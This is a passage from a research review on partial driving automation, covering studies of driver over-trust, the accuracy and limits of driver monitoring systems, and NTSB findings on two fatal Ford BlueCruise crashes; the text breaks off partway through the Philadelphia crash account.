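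If steady performance breeds complacency, an occasional failure may not be enough to prevent it. In the study by Victor and colleagues, the car of the 16 drivers who had the manual drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before they met the garbage bag. Six of them did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 still hit the bag. Either the car's visible mistake did not teach the group to expect a different kind of mistake, or its effect had worn off within 15 minutes.

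### What drivers do after a month

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) used in-car cameras to record ten people who commuted for a week in a Tesla with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. No experimenter sat beside them. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel, and their individual glances were longer when Autopilot was on.

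*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, by Morando and colleagues (2021), analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Glances away from the road were again longer while Autopilot was active, and glances related to driving, which would include mirror checks, were less frequent. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, by the same team in 2021, followed 16 Tesla owners. As soon as the owners engaged Autopilot, they looked down and at the central screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. They already knew their cars, and the trust they acted on may have taken months to form.

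In 2021, Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported on ten people who borrowed a Volvo for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers within the lane and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports little or no difference from manual driving at first, but after a month the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement when using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start. This fits a simple explanation in which newcomers start cautiously, then trust the system more and pay less attention as they gain experience.

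Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) complicate this story in their follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They re-analysed the first ten drivers as group A and added two new groups. The figures below, from the version they released in 2024 as *Rinse and repeat*, give the percentage of highway time drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling something else.

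| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 7.9 |

As expected, drivers in groups A and B were more careful with the automation than without it at first, and then relaxed. Group C's drivers did not relax over the month because they were already distracted about a third of the time at the start. The 2025 study therefore adds that some drivers had no cautious early period, or had one too short for two-week averages to show. A rule of supervising new users closely for two weeks and then trusting them would mean supervising groups A and B when they were most careful and stopping as they relaxed. It would also be wrong for group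 C, whose distraction did not develop with experience.

Reagan and colleagues suggest that group C differed because its drivers, whom they had recruited for their highway mileage, spent more time in the conditions where the system works well. But Volvo dealers had also updated the software between groups, improving the lane centring and later the reminders. In training, groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Any of these differences could have raised the drivers' trust from the first day, and the study can't separate their effects.

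The last column of the table also warrants caution. Group B's jump to 24.7% is based on about 36 minutes of driving, and nearly all of the increase came from activities such as eating and grooming. In the last two weeks, only group B was significantly more distracted overall with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. Across all three groups, the evidence is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size.

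Drivers also learned to respond to attention reminders before they escalated. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a Tesla for a month. At the time, Autopilot detected attention through small turning forces on the steering wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and escalated warnings fell by 64%.

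The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them, and they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. The escalations alone would have made them look like better supervisors. About half the warnings went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, so the averages do not show that the reminders barely affected at least one person.

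### Knowing the limits and keeping in practice

Supervising an automated car takes two skills. The driver has to know what the system can't do and be able to drive well when it stops driving.

Experience with one car's partial automation might be a handicap in another. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares how systems respond when a driver nudges the wheel to adjust the car's position within its lane. Steering support stays on in Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist but stops in the General Motors and Tesla systems studied. A driver who switches from a Ford to a Tesla could make the same small correction out of habit and wrongly assume the car was still steering.

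Training has had mixed results. In Victor and colleagues' study, trained drivers crashed about as often as the 16 who had only read the manual (27% against 31%), even though the training had described almost exactly the kind of failure they later encountered. Most of the trained drivers had taken the class between one day and two weeks earlier.

One explanation comes from Lee and See's theory that people base trust on how a machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do, and that they draw inferences from one to another. A class explains how the car works, but drivers also saw it perform smoothly for half an hour, and they seem to have expected the same in situations they had never seen it handle. When asked why they trusted the car, several mentioned how well it had kept its lane and its distance. Their inference is natural, but good lane keeping doesn't show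 whether a car can detect a garbage bag.

Practice improves drivers' speed more than instruction seems to improve their trust. Drivers in the studies Zhang and colleagues collected were quicker at their second takeover, but responding faster to warnings doesn't help when the car fails to detect an obstacle and gives no warning. Training may still help in ways these studies did not test, for example if drivers repeatedly experienced the car failing to stop and had to avoid the obstacle themselves.

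In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that manual skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Automation also tends to hand back control when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Victor and colleagues cite Onnasch and others' meta-analysis of 18 studies, mostly outside driving, which found that more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures.

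How far this applies to motorists is uncertain. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers were less stable and strayed further from their line after taking over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle. But that loss appeared within a single session and reflects a break in the link between looking and steering, which a few minutes of driving might restore. Detecting long-term loss would require a study of people who had let a car do most of their driving for years, and a four-week trial is much too short. Most owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand on ordinary streets, and participants in Reagan and colleagues' study drove manually for more than three-fifths of their highway time. Skill fade among drivers is plausible, and will become more so as automation covers more roads, but there is much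 less evidence for it than for over-trust.

### Could trust be a condition of use?

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask drivers about it. After the drive, Victor and colleagues had participants rate from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Those who crashed gave an average rating of 6.24, compared with 3.84 among those who avoided the obstacle. This large difference looks like a promising basis for a gate, a rule that would permit or refuse the automation according to the driver's score.

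Ratings among the 55 drivers who avoided the object had a standard deviation of 2.09, so many of them also trusted the car highly. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a rule that refused anyone scoring 6 or 7 would have stopped about 18 or 19 of the 21 who crashed, along with about a dozen who avoided the object. That might be acceptable, but a larger problem is that the drivers gave their ratings after the event. Those who had just hit the bag had a reason to say they had trusted the car, while those who had steered around it knew that the car hadn't braked, which may have lowered their ratings. These figures therefore don't show that the same question, asked at the start of a journey, would pick out the same people. Owners would also soon learn which answer lets them use the system.

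Questionnaires about general attitudes to automation are worse at identifying good supervisors. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Screening out high scorers would have excluded the better supervisors. People inclined to trust may also be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, a possible explanation that Lee and See think deserves more research.

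Behaviour is harder to fake, and a car can record it continuously. Earlier research summarised by Victor and colleagues links higher trust with less time watching the road, so long glances away may indicate over-trust. But behaviour becomes a weaker sign of trust when the car enforces it. Once reminders had brought nearly everyone's eyes back to the road, gaze was much less useful for identifying who trusted the car too much. The same happened with the Tesla drivers, who came to nudge the wheel to quiet the reminder. Mueller and colleagues write that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

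Whether drivers take hold of the wheel may be more revealing. Among the 16 drivers who had read the manual, all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel by the last 5 seconds, and none of the five who crashed had. The difference is clear, but it appeared too late for a car to make much use of it, and the group was very small. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019), by several of the same researchers, later described an algorithm for predicting such crashes. For now, it seems safer for designers to estimate trust from a driver's history and habits than to use it as a reading that could switch a feature on or off.

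Correcting over-trust is even harder. Attention reminders change where drivers look, and Victor and colleagues mention earlier work in which altering the car's control behaviour also brought drivers' eyes back to the road. Neither result shows that the drivers changed their minds about what the car could do.

Another approach is to give drivers less automation to rely on. For a simulator experiment with 91 participants, De Winter and co-authors designed a system in which the person drives and the automation takes control only when an eye tracker detects distraction. In some versions, the car does not announce that the backup is active, so that drivers have less chance to learn to rely on it. The system still depends on gaze, but it needs to infer less from where the driver looks, because a driver who is looking at a garbage bag is already steering and has no reason to wait for the car to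 act.

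## Can a car tell whether its driver is fit to supervise?

De Winter's backup system, like any other rule about the driver, works only as well as the driver's state can be measured. No sensor records fitness to supervise, so engineers have to infer it. A driver monitoring system (DMS) does this in stages, each of which can add an error. A sensor records something physical, such as the position of an eyelid. Software turns seconds or minutes of recordings into a number and compares it with a threshold. If the number crosses the threshold, the car issues a warning or responds in some other way.

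When a driver looks down at a phone at 100 km/h, a camera can detect it even in the dark, because an infrared lamp lights the driver's face. Software finds the head and eyes in the image, calculates where they point and assigns the gaze to a zone of the cabin. A timer runs while the gaze stays in the zone low down in front of the driver, so the software doesn't need to recognise the phone. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for a British government agency, describes the limits set by European Union rules. The warning normally has to come within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The timer can itself be a weak point, as crash investigators found with Ford's system.

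### What each sensor picks up

The oldest drowsiness detectors measure the driving rather than the driver's face. Volvo launched one in 2007 that used a forward-facing camera to check how steadily the car held its lane. Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with one that analysed steering movements along with more than 70 other inputs, including crosswinds. Sleepy drivers make fewer small corrections at the wheel and more large, fast ones. But a Level 2 car does the steering, so this signal disappears when the driver becomes a supervisor. For that reason, Prendez and colleagues, who reviewed monitoring technology in 2024 for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), judged steering unsuitable as a sign of drowsiness in such cars.

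Level 2 cars have used steering wheel sensors to detect the driver's hands, either by touch or by torque, the small turning force a hand applies. Both types can show that a hand is on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking or whether the driver is awake enough to react. Torque sensors also miss hands that rest on the wheel without turning it, as happened to Tesla drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study.

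A camera comes closer to measuring attention. Software can estimate where the driver is looking, roughly from the angle of the head and more precisely from the eyes, so it can distinguish a driver who is facing the road from one who is reading the central screen. It can't determine what the driver has taken in or what the driver expects the car to do.

The same camera can estimate fatigue from the eyelids. The usual measure is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure:

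PERCLOS = 100 × (time with the eyelids covering at least 80% of the pupils) / (length of the time window)

A driver whose eyes are nearly shut for a total of 9 seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%. Eyelids may droop because of lack of sleep, boredom or alcohol, and the drooping alone doesn't show which. They also tend to droop late in the onset of drowsiness. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*, a pilot study from November 2025, notes that methods using behaviour or bodily signals generally detect drowsiness only after the driver's alertness has dropped markedly.

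Heart and breathing signals could in principle reveal the decline earlier, according to Deans and colleagues, though they don't show where the driver is looking. The most accurate sensors are awkward to wear, and nobody knows how accurate a smartwatch would be in ordinary driving. Accuracy also depends on how many levels of drowsiness the software has to distinguish. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* describes a simulator experiment by Ebrahimian and colleagues with 30 people, in which software used heart rate and breathing to sort drivers into three levels with 91% accuracy. With five levels, accuracy fell to 67%.

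Alcohol sensors measure a substance in the body rather than inferring impairment from behaviour. A long-running American research programme is developing two of them, one that samples the driver's breath and one that measures alcohol through the skin when the driver touches it. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), no car in production can yet passively measure whether a driver has reached the American threshold of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. A passive measurement requires no action from the driver, such as blowing into a tube. Even a perfect alcohol sensor would not detect fatigue in a sober driver who had been awake all night.

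### What counts as drowsy?

To validate a detector, researchers need a reference measure of when the driver was drowsy. They then calculate the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of drowsy periods in which it raises an alarm, and its specificity, which is the share of alert periods in which it stays silent.

The most widely used reference is the driver's own rating of their sleepiness. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) runs from 1, extremely alert, to 9, fighting sleep. *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* describes how Swedish researchers developed the scale alongside laboratory recordings of brain waves and eye movements, after finding that these recordings changed when very tired people missed signals on a simple visual test. The EU's drowsiness rules require a warning at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The system has to detect at least 40% of such cases,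 and the rules set no numerical limit on false alarms. Manufacturers run the validation themselves, on the road or in a simulator, with as few as ten people.

Recent evidence suggests that the scale measures drowsiness rather poorly in a moving car. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026) uses data from 61 normally rested people who drove an instrumented car on real roads, in monotonous conditions chosen to make them drowsy. Compared with four reference indices, the drivers' own ratings picked up 64% to 74% of drowsy periods and gave false alarms in 22% to 32% of alert ones. Drivers tended to rate themselves as drowsier than the researcher in the car rated them. PERCLOS, long eye closures and trained observers' ratings all picked up more of the drowsy periods, and combinations of measures did better than single ones.

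If those figures hold more widely, a detector that reproduced drivers' ratings perfectly would still misclassify about a quarter of alert driving. A low score against the KSS might also reflect errors in the ratings rather than in the detector. Rating their own sleepiness could even wake drivers up, which would change the rating. SAFER's *The alerting effect of sleepiness self-ratings*, a Swedish project from December 2025, set out to measure whether this happens and how long the effect lasts.

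Sleep laboratories use a more objective reference by testing whether a person responds to a signal. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, a 2023 review, tabulates experiments that compared eye measures with missed responses. PERCLOS performed best in two experiments with 42 and 40 hours of sleep deprivation, and in a third after a single night of four hours' sleep. In other experiments, measures that included eyelid speed did better. A missed signal is closer than a self-rating to what matters in a takeover, but people who have been awake for 40 hours are much easier to identify than a commuter at the end of a long shift. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) attributes part of the gap between laboratory and road to differences in method, since some researchers deprive people of sleep and others bore them, and a detector trained on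 one kind of drowsiness may not recognise the other.

The accuracy figures in older papers are mainly of historical interest. Deans and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Albadawi and colleagues in which camera systems scored between 72% and nearly 100%. Most of those scores came from laboratories that used different test procedures, and in many of the datasets people were pretending to be tired, for example by faking a yawn.

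In January 2026 Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, introduced targets that reflect its assessors' more sober view of what manufacturers can deliver.

| Driver state | Share of events the system should detect | Most false alerts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Long glance away from the road | 80% | 1 in 20 hours of driving |
| Repeated short glances away | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Phone use | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
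| Drowsiness | 40% | 1 in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Impairment other than fatigue | No target | 1 in 2 hours |

A system could miss six in ten cases of a driver falling asleep and still meet the recommendation, though the recommendation is a minimum and good systems may exceed it. Deans and colleagues suggest that the detection targets may be low because the technology is immature, or to keep false alerts rare so that drivers leave the system on. They found no published tests that would let a buyer compare the accuracy of different products.

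American regulators don't have such figures either. At its research meeting in November 2025, NHTSA described a project on the risks of driver monitoring in Level 2 and Level 3 cars. According to LexBlog, which publishes commentary by lawyers, the agency was reviewing earlier studies, cataloguing current systems and analysing how they might fail, and would report later. NHTSA has separately planned a trial, which it says is meant to develop a method for assessing whether a monitoring system determines the driver's state accurately. About 68 people would take part, with one track for distraction and another for drowsiness, including distraction while drowsy. Twelve of them would do both, which would show how detection changes within one person as well as between people.

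### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. As an illustration, suppose drivers are drowsy in 2% of 10,000 five-minute intervals, or about 833 hours of driving. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which would be very good by the standards above.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
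|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Alert | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are true, or about 27%. The detector makes a mistake in just one alert interval in 20, but there are 49 times as many alert intervals as drowsy ones. In general, if p is the share of intervals that are drowsy,

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

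For a warning, 27% may be good enough. A false alarm briefly irritates the driver, while a true one might prevent a crash. But irritated drivers may start ignoring the warnings or turn them off. Here they would get a false alarm every 1.7 hours on average, slightly more often than Euro NCAP recommends. Real drivers seem fairly tolerant of their current systems. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 American owners of cars with a camera-based system, and 87% said they had it on for most or all drives, although some of the alerts had seemed false to them. Among those who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37% a drowsiness alert.

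A shutdown is harder to justify on the same evidence. If each alarm switched the automation off, alert drivers would lose it 490 times for every 180 times drowsy drivers did. Each shutdown would also require the driver to take over, which carries risk.

Designers can improve these odds by requiring a second alarm, though this leaves a drowsy driver supervising for another five minutes. If errors in successive intervals were independent and the drowsy drivers stayed drowsy, two alarms in a row would flag 81% of drowsy cases and 0.25% of alert ones, and about 87% of the double alarms would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. An alert driver whose eyes appear half closed on camera at noon will look the same at 12:05, so the second reading will repeat the mistake.

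Context helps more reliably. On a long drive late at night, drowsiness might affect 20% of intervals rather than 2%, and the same detector's alarms would then be correct 82% of the time. This is why it helps to feed the time of day and the length of the drive into drowsiness detectors, as manufacturers have long done. Some haulage fleets also use human reviewers. In one commercial system that Deans and colleagues describe, trained analysts review each incident and alert the fleet manager only if they confirm that the driver was fatigued. The supplier credits the system with a 93% fall in fatigue events, but Deans and colleagues found no independent evidence for such claims.

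Errors are a much bigger problem for alcohol detection. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even a detector with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors. If the car checked once per trip, the total would be higher, at 227 million. NHTSA also cites an official estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. At that rate, only 36% of the people stopped from driving by a detector with 99.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would be impaired. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to that accuracy.

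### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about work. Deans and colleagues describe this as looking without seeing, and note that even a camera-based system can miss it. The EU's distraction rules cover only visual distraction, because regulators considered the technology for detecting mental distraction too immature. Prendez and colleagues cite studies in which people supervising automation, even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, often failed to respond promptly to a threat, much like the Volvo employees who hit the garbage bag.

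A forward gaze can be a misleading sign that a driver is fit to supervise. Brown, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance*, fitted a production-grade monitoring camera to a driving simulator in Iowa. Thirty-six people drove it sober, then at four falling levels of breath alcohol, from roughly 0.10 to 0.055, as measured by a breathalyser. After drinking, they wandered more within their lane and their eyes opened less. But at the two higher alcohol levels they also kept their eyes on the centre of the road slightly more than when sober, about 84% of the time at the highest level compared with 82%. A system that rewarded drivers for looking ahead would therefore have rated them slightly more attentive at the highest alcohol level than when sober.

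Brown and colleagues then tested how well the camera's measures could predict whether someone was over a given limit. Their models did fairly well at detecting any alcohol at all but poorly at the 0.08 threshold, where Somers' D, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, fell to 0.26. Given one drive above the threshold and one below, a model with that score would pick out the right one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Brown and colleagues conclude that these summary measures lack the sensitivity and specificity to identify drunk drivers without further information. Their design also made it hard to separate the effects of alcohol from tiredness, because everyone drove at the lower alcohol levels last. The two would be hard to separate in a car as well, since drowsiness also narrows the eyes.

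An earlier research programme for NHTSA had more encouraging results. *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (Brown, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms using data from inside the vehicle could detect distraction, drowsiness and alcohol, and could largely tell them apart. The two results may be compatible, because the Iowa camera study deliberately left out steering and pedal inputs, which might have improved its predictions. But in a Level 2 car the automation does much of the steering and speed control, so the car may have to rely almost entirely on the camera.

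A car might get around this by comparing the driver's glances with events on the road. A driver who looks ahead but never glances at a merging lorry may not be following the traffic. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed a study of a prototype "contextual" system that would combine information from inside and outside the car, according to the National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026). Such a system might be better at detecting mind-wandering on a busy road, but it would help less on an empty one, where supervision is dullest and there is little to glance at.

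### Faces, eyes and glasses

Monitoring cameras don't work equally well for everyone. Deans and colleagues say that skin colour, narrow eye openings, glasses, sunglasses, facial hair and masks can all cause problems. Suppliers told them that performance had improved greatly in two or three years as training data grew, but that it was still hard to make a system work for all drivers. The manual for one add-on fatigue monitor warns that it does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows.

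The size of the differences is much less clear, because published accuracy figures are rarely broken down by group. Only four of the 36 people in the Iowa alcohol study had either of the two darkest skin types on a six-point scale, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Even a camera that fails for half of drivers with these skin types would work for all four about one time in 16.

In the Iowa study, drinking narrowed drivers' eye opening by less than a millimetre, from about 9.5 mm to between 8.6 and 8.9 mm. A system with a fixed threshold might therefore classify someone with naturally narrower eyes as always drowsy, and miss the change when a wide-eyed driver's lids begin to droop. Comparing drivers with their own baseline should help. Brown and colleagues could explain 56% of the variation in lane-keeping with a model that accounted for the driver and the stretch of road, compared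 with 36% for a general model. But a car has to learn the baseline while the driver is alert, which it can't do if the driver sets off exhausted. It could store a baseline from earlier trips, although privacy law restricts how far a car may identify its driver.

A camera that can't find the driver's eyes causes a different problem. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system won't engage if the driver wears very dark glasses or lenses that block infrared light. This is safe, and a driver can usually take sunglasses off, but someone whose face the camera can't track has no similar fix. Deans and colleagues observe that manufacturers can rely to some extent on the driver fitting the technology because the automation is optional. Euro NCAP now checks performance across age, sex, height, skin complexion and eyelid opening, and requires the system to keep working fully across some of these variables. The EU's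 monitoring rules contain no explicit equivalent.

### What drivers learn from being monitored

Validation studies usually recruit people who have no reason to outwit the equipment, unlike owners, who want fewer interruptions. Deans and colleagues report that drivers found ways around the early torque-based checks, and that this was one reason manufacturers turned to cameras. Most adaptation is probably less deliberate, as with the drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study who learned the timing of the Tesla's warnings.

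Drivers can adapt less easily to a camera than to a torque sensor, because satisfying the camera usually requires looking at the road, which is useful in itself. But they can do that without paying any more attention to what the car is doing. Accuracy measured in a two-hour session is therefore probably higher than it would be over years of use, and designers would need to repeat the validation with experienced owners. NHTSA has sought approval for an experiment on how drivers interact with Level 2 cars that monitor them, though a one-time experiment may be too short to capture habits that take months to form.

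### From gaze to trust

Cars can measure some parts of the operator's state much better than others. From best to worst, a reasonable ranking today is:

1. Attention, if it means where the driver is looking. A camera can follow it from second to second, and researchers can check the result against video. Attention in the fuller sense, which includes thinking about the traffic, would rank well below fatigue.
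2. Fatigue. Eyes that stay shut for more than two seconds are strong evidence, but by then the driver is already in danger. Earlier stages are harder to detect, and researchers still disagree about the reference measure.
3. Impairment. Alcohol would come first if every driver had to blow into a breathalyser before setting off, as some convicted drunk drivers already do. Without the driver's cooperation, no production car can measure it, and a camera is only a little better than guessing near the legal limit.
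4. Skill. None of these sensors measures it, but skill changes slowly enough that a periodic test, or a record of how much someone has recently driven by hand, could stand in for a live reading.
5. Trust. None of these sensors measures it either, and an occasional test would be a poorer substitute than it is for skill, because the right amount of trust changes with the road.

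## What do crash investigations show about attention rules?

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es (model year 2022) ran into stationary vehicles, and three people died. Both cars were running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, in the mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. Each car continuously measured where its driver was looking, and its monitoring system had rated the driver attentive for the last 5 seconds before the crash. The fullest account is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026, HIR-26-02) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States and can recommend changes but not impose them.

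| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in a work zone) |
| Who died | Driver of a Honda standing in the centre lane | Drivers of two cars standing in the left lane |
| State of the Ford's driver | Distracted; no sign of alcohol or fatigue | Estimated blood alcohol 0.14–0.19 g/dL; cannabis also present |
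| Monitoring system's rating | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| Probable cause, according to NTSB | Distraction, likely from the navigation screen, stemming from over-reliance on BlueCruise | Alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone, stemming from over-reliance and misuse |

Neither driver braked or steered before impact, and neither did the automation.

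### Five seconds in San Antonio

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head, and it starts a timer when the driver looks away from the windscreen. After 5 continuous seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the alerts become more insistent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. But a single look at the road, even for 0.2 seconds, resets the timer.

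The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The monitoring system stored five readings a second, so investigators could reconstruct where he looked. The distances below assume a steady 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda at the start | Where he looked | For how long | Timer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 167 m | Screen | 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s |
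| 3.6 to 3.2 | 120 m | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 107 m | Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 m | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 m | Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | 7 m | Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

The driver looked away for 4 of the 5 seconds, but no single look was long enough to trigger an alert. None of the three recorded looks at the screen exceeded 2 seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends to manufacturers designing in-car displays. The danger came from looking away repeatedly, and the timer did not count earlier looks. Under the same rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, with eyes off the road 96% of the time, without ever getting a warning.

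The 0.2-second look that Ford's reset accepted is also too short to detect hazards reliably. In an experiment by Wolfe and others (2019), which NTSB cites, younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds of video to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed about 0.45. Those viewers had good reason to expect hazards, because half of the scenes contained one. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, which is closer to what a driver expects on a quiet motorway, and people given a brief look at each scene missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards.

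The rule had worked twice before the crash. The car alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road and had been in view for roughly 4 seconds. He presumably looked up, since the alert did not escalate, but 3 seconds later he was looking at the screen again. The driver of a car ahead of him had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

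The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It adds the 4 seconds recorded at the end to two earlier looks, each counted as 5 to 8 seconds because the data don't show whether the alert came after 5 seconds or after 8. But most of the look that triggered the first alert happened before the 30-second window began. Counting only the time inside the window gives 10 to 13 seconds, plus any short glances the car did not record.

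This driver was experienced with the car, which he had bought new and driven nearly 12,000 miles. Earlier in the trip, he had put his hands on the wheel within 2 seconds of each request. According to Ford's notes, he later said "he was definitely paying attention to the road". He may well have believed it, since he kept looking up and the car had stopped warning him.

A photograph from the monitoring camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows the driver's left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and he had been driving for only about half an hour, so the camera may have caught a blink. But BlueCruise could not have responded to drowsiness, because Ford designed its monitoring to detect only distraction. Ford's separate drowsiness detector relies on steering movements, so it works only in manual driving.

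The car's limits made the driver's attention more important than he probably knew. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because its sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect braking systems of that generation to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed. Drivers could still use hands-free mode up to 80 mph. Avoiding a stopped car at night above 65 mph therefore depended almost entirely on the driver, and the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

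### Would a stricter timer have helped?

Euro NCAP's criteria address the pattern directly. According to NTSB's summary of the October 2025 version, a car should warn the driver after a single look away of more than 3 seconds. It should also detect repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds away from the road within any 30-second period, and only a look at the road lasting 2 full seconds resets that count. Euro NCAP has since issued a newer version, the *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). Ford built the two cars years before either version, so the criteria can illustrate what a better rule could do but can't establish whether Ford broke one.

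In the last 5 seconds, the driver never watched the road for the 2 seconds needed to reset the count. The result depends on when he had last done so, but the recording doesn't cover his earlier glances.

| Last 2-second look at the road | Time away on the count | When the 10-second warning would come |
|---|---|---|
| Before the look that triggered the first alert | At least 10 s by the second alert | No later than 8 s before impact |
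| Between the two alerts | At least 9 s by impact | Uncertain, and perhaps too late to help |
| After the second alert | At most about 5 s | Never |

Even in the first case, the warning might have come no earlier than the alert the driver received. The cumulative rule would clearly have triggered a warning for someone who never looked up for 2 seconds at a time, but the evidence doesn't establish that this was true of him.

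The result for the simpler 3-second limit is more certain. It would have alerted him at least 10 seconds before impact instead of 8, when the Honda was already in view. At his speed, those 2 seconds are a gain of 67 metres. But he looked at the road too briefly after the later alert, and he might have done the same after an earlier one. A warning that continued until he had watched the road for 2 seconds might have helped more than an earlier warning.

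Drivers could learn to satisfy the stricter rule too. If a 2-second look at the road clears the whole count, a driver could look away for just under 3 seconds at a time until the total neared 10 seconds, watch the road for 2 seconds and start again. That driver would be looking away roughly four-fifths of the time, but the rule is still much better than one that permits 96%.

### Philadelphia: looking ahead at a phone

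The system recorded the Philadelphia driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds before impact, so no timer would have flagged her in that period. A photograph from 2 seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with both eyes open, her forearms near the top of the wheel and a dark, straight-edged object in her left hand.

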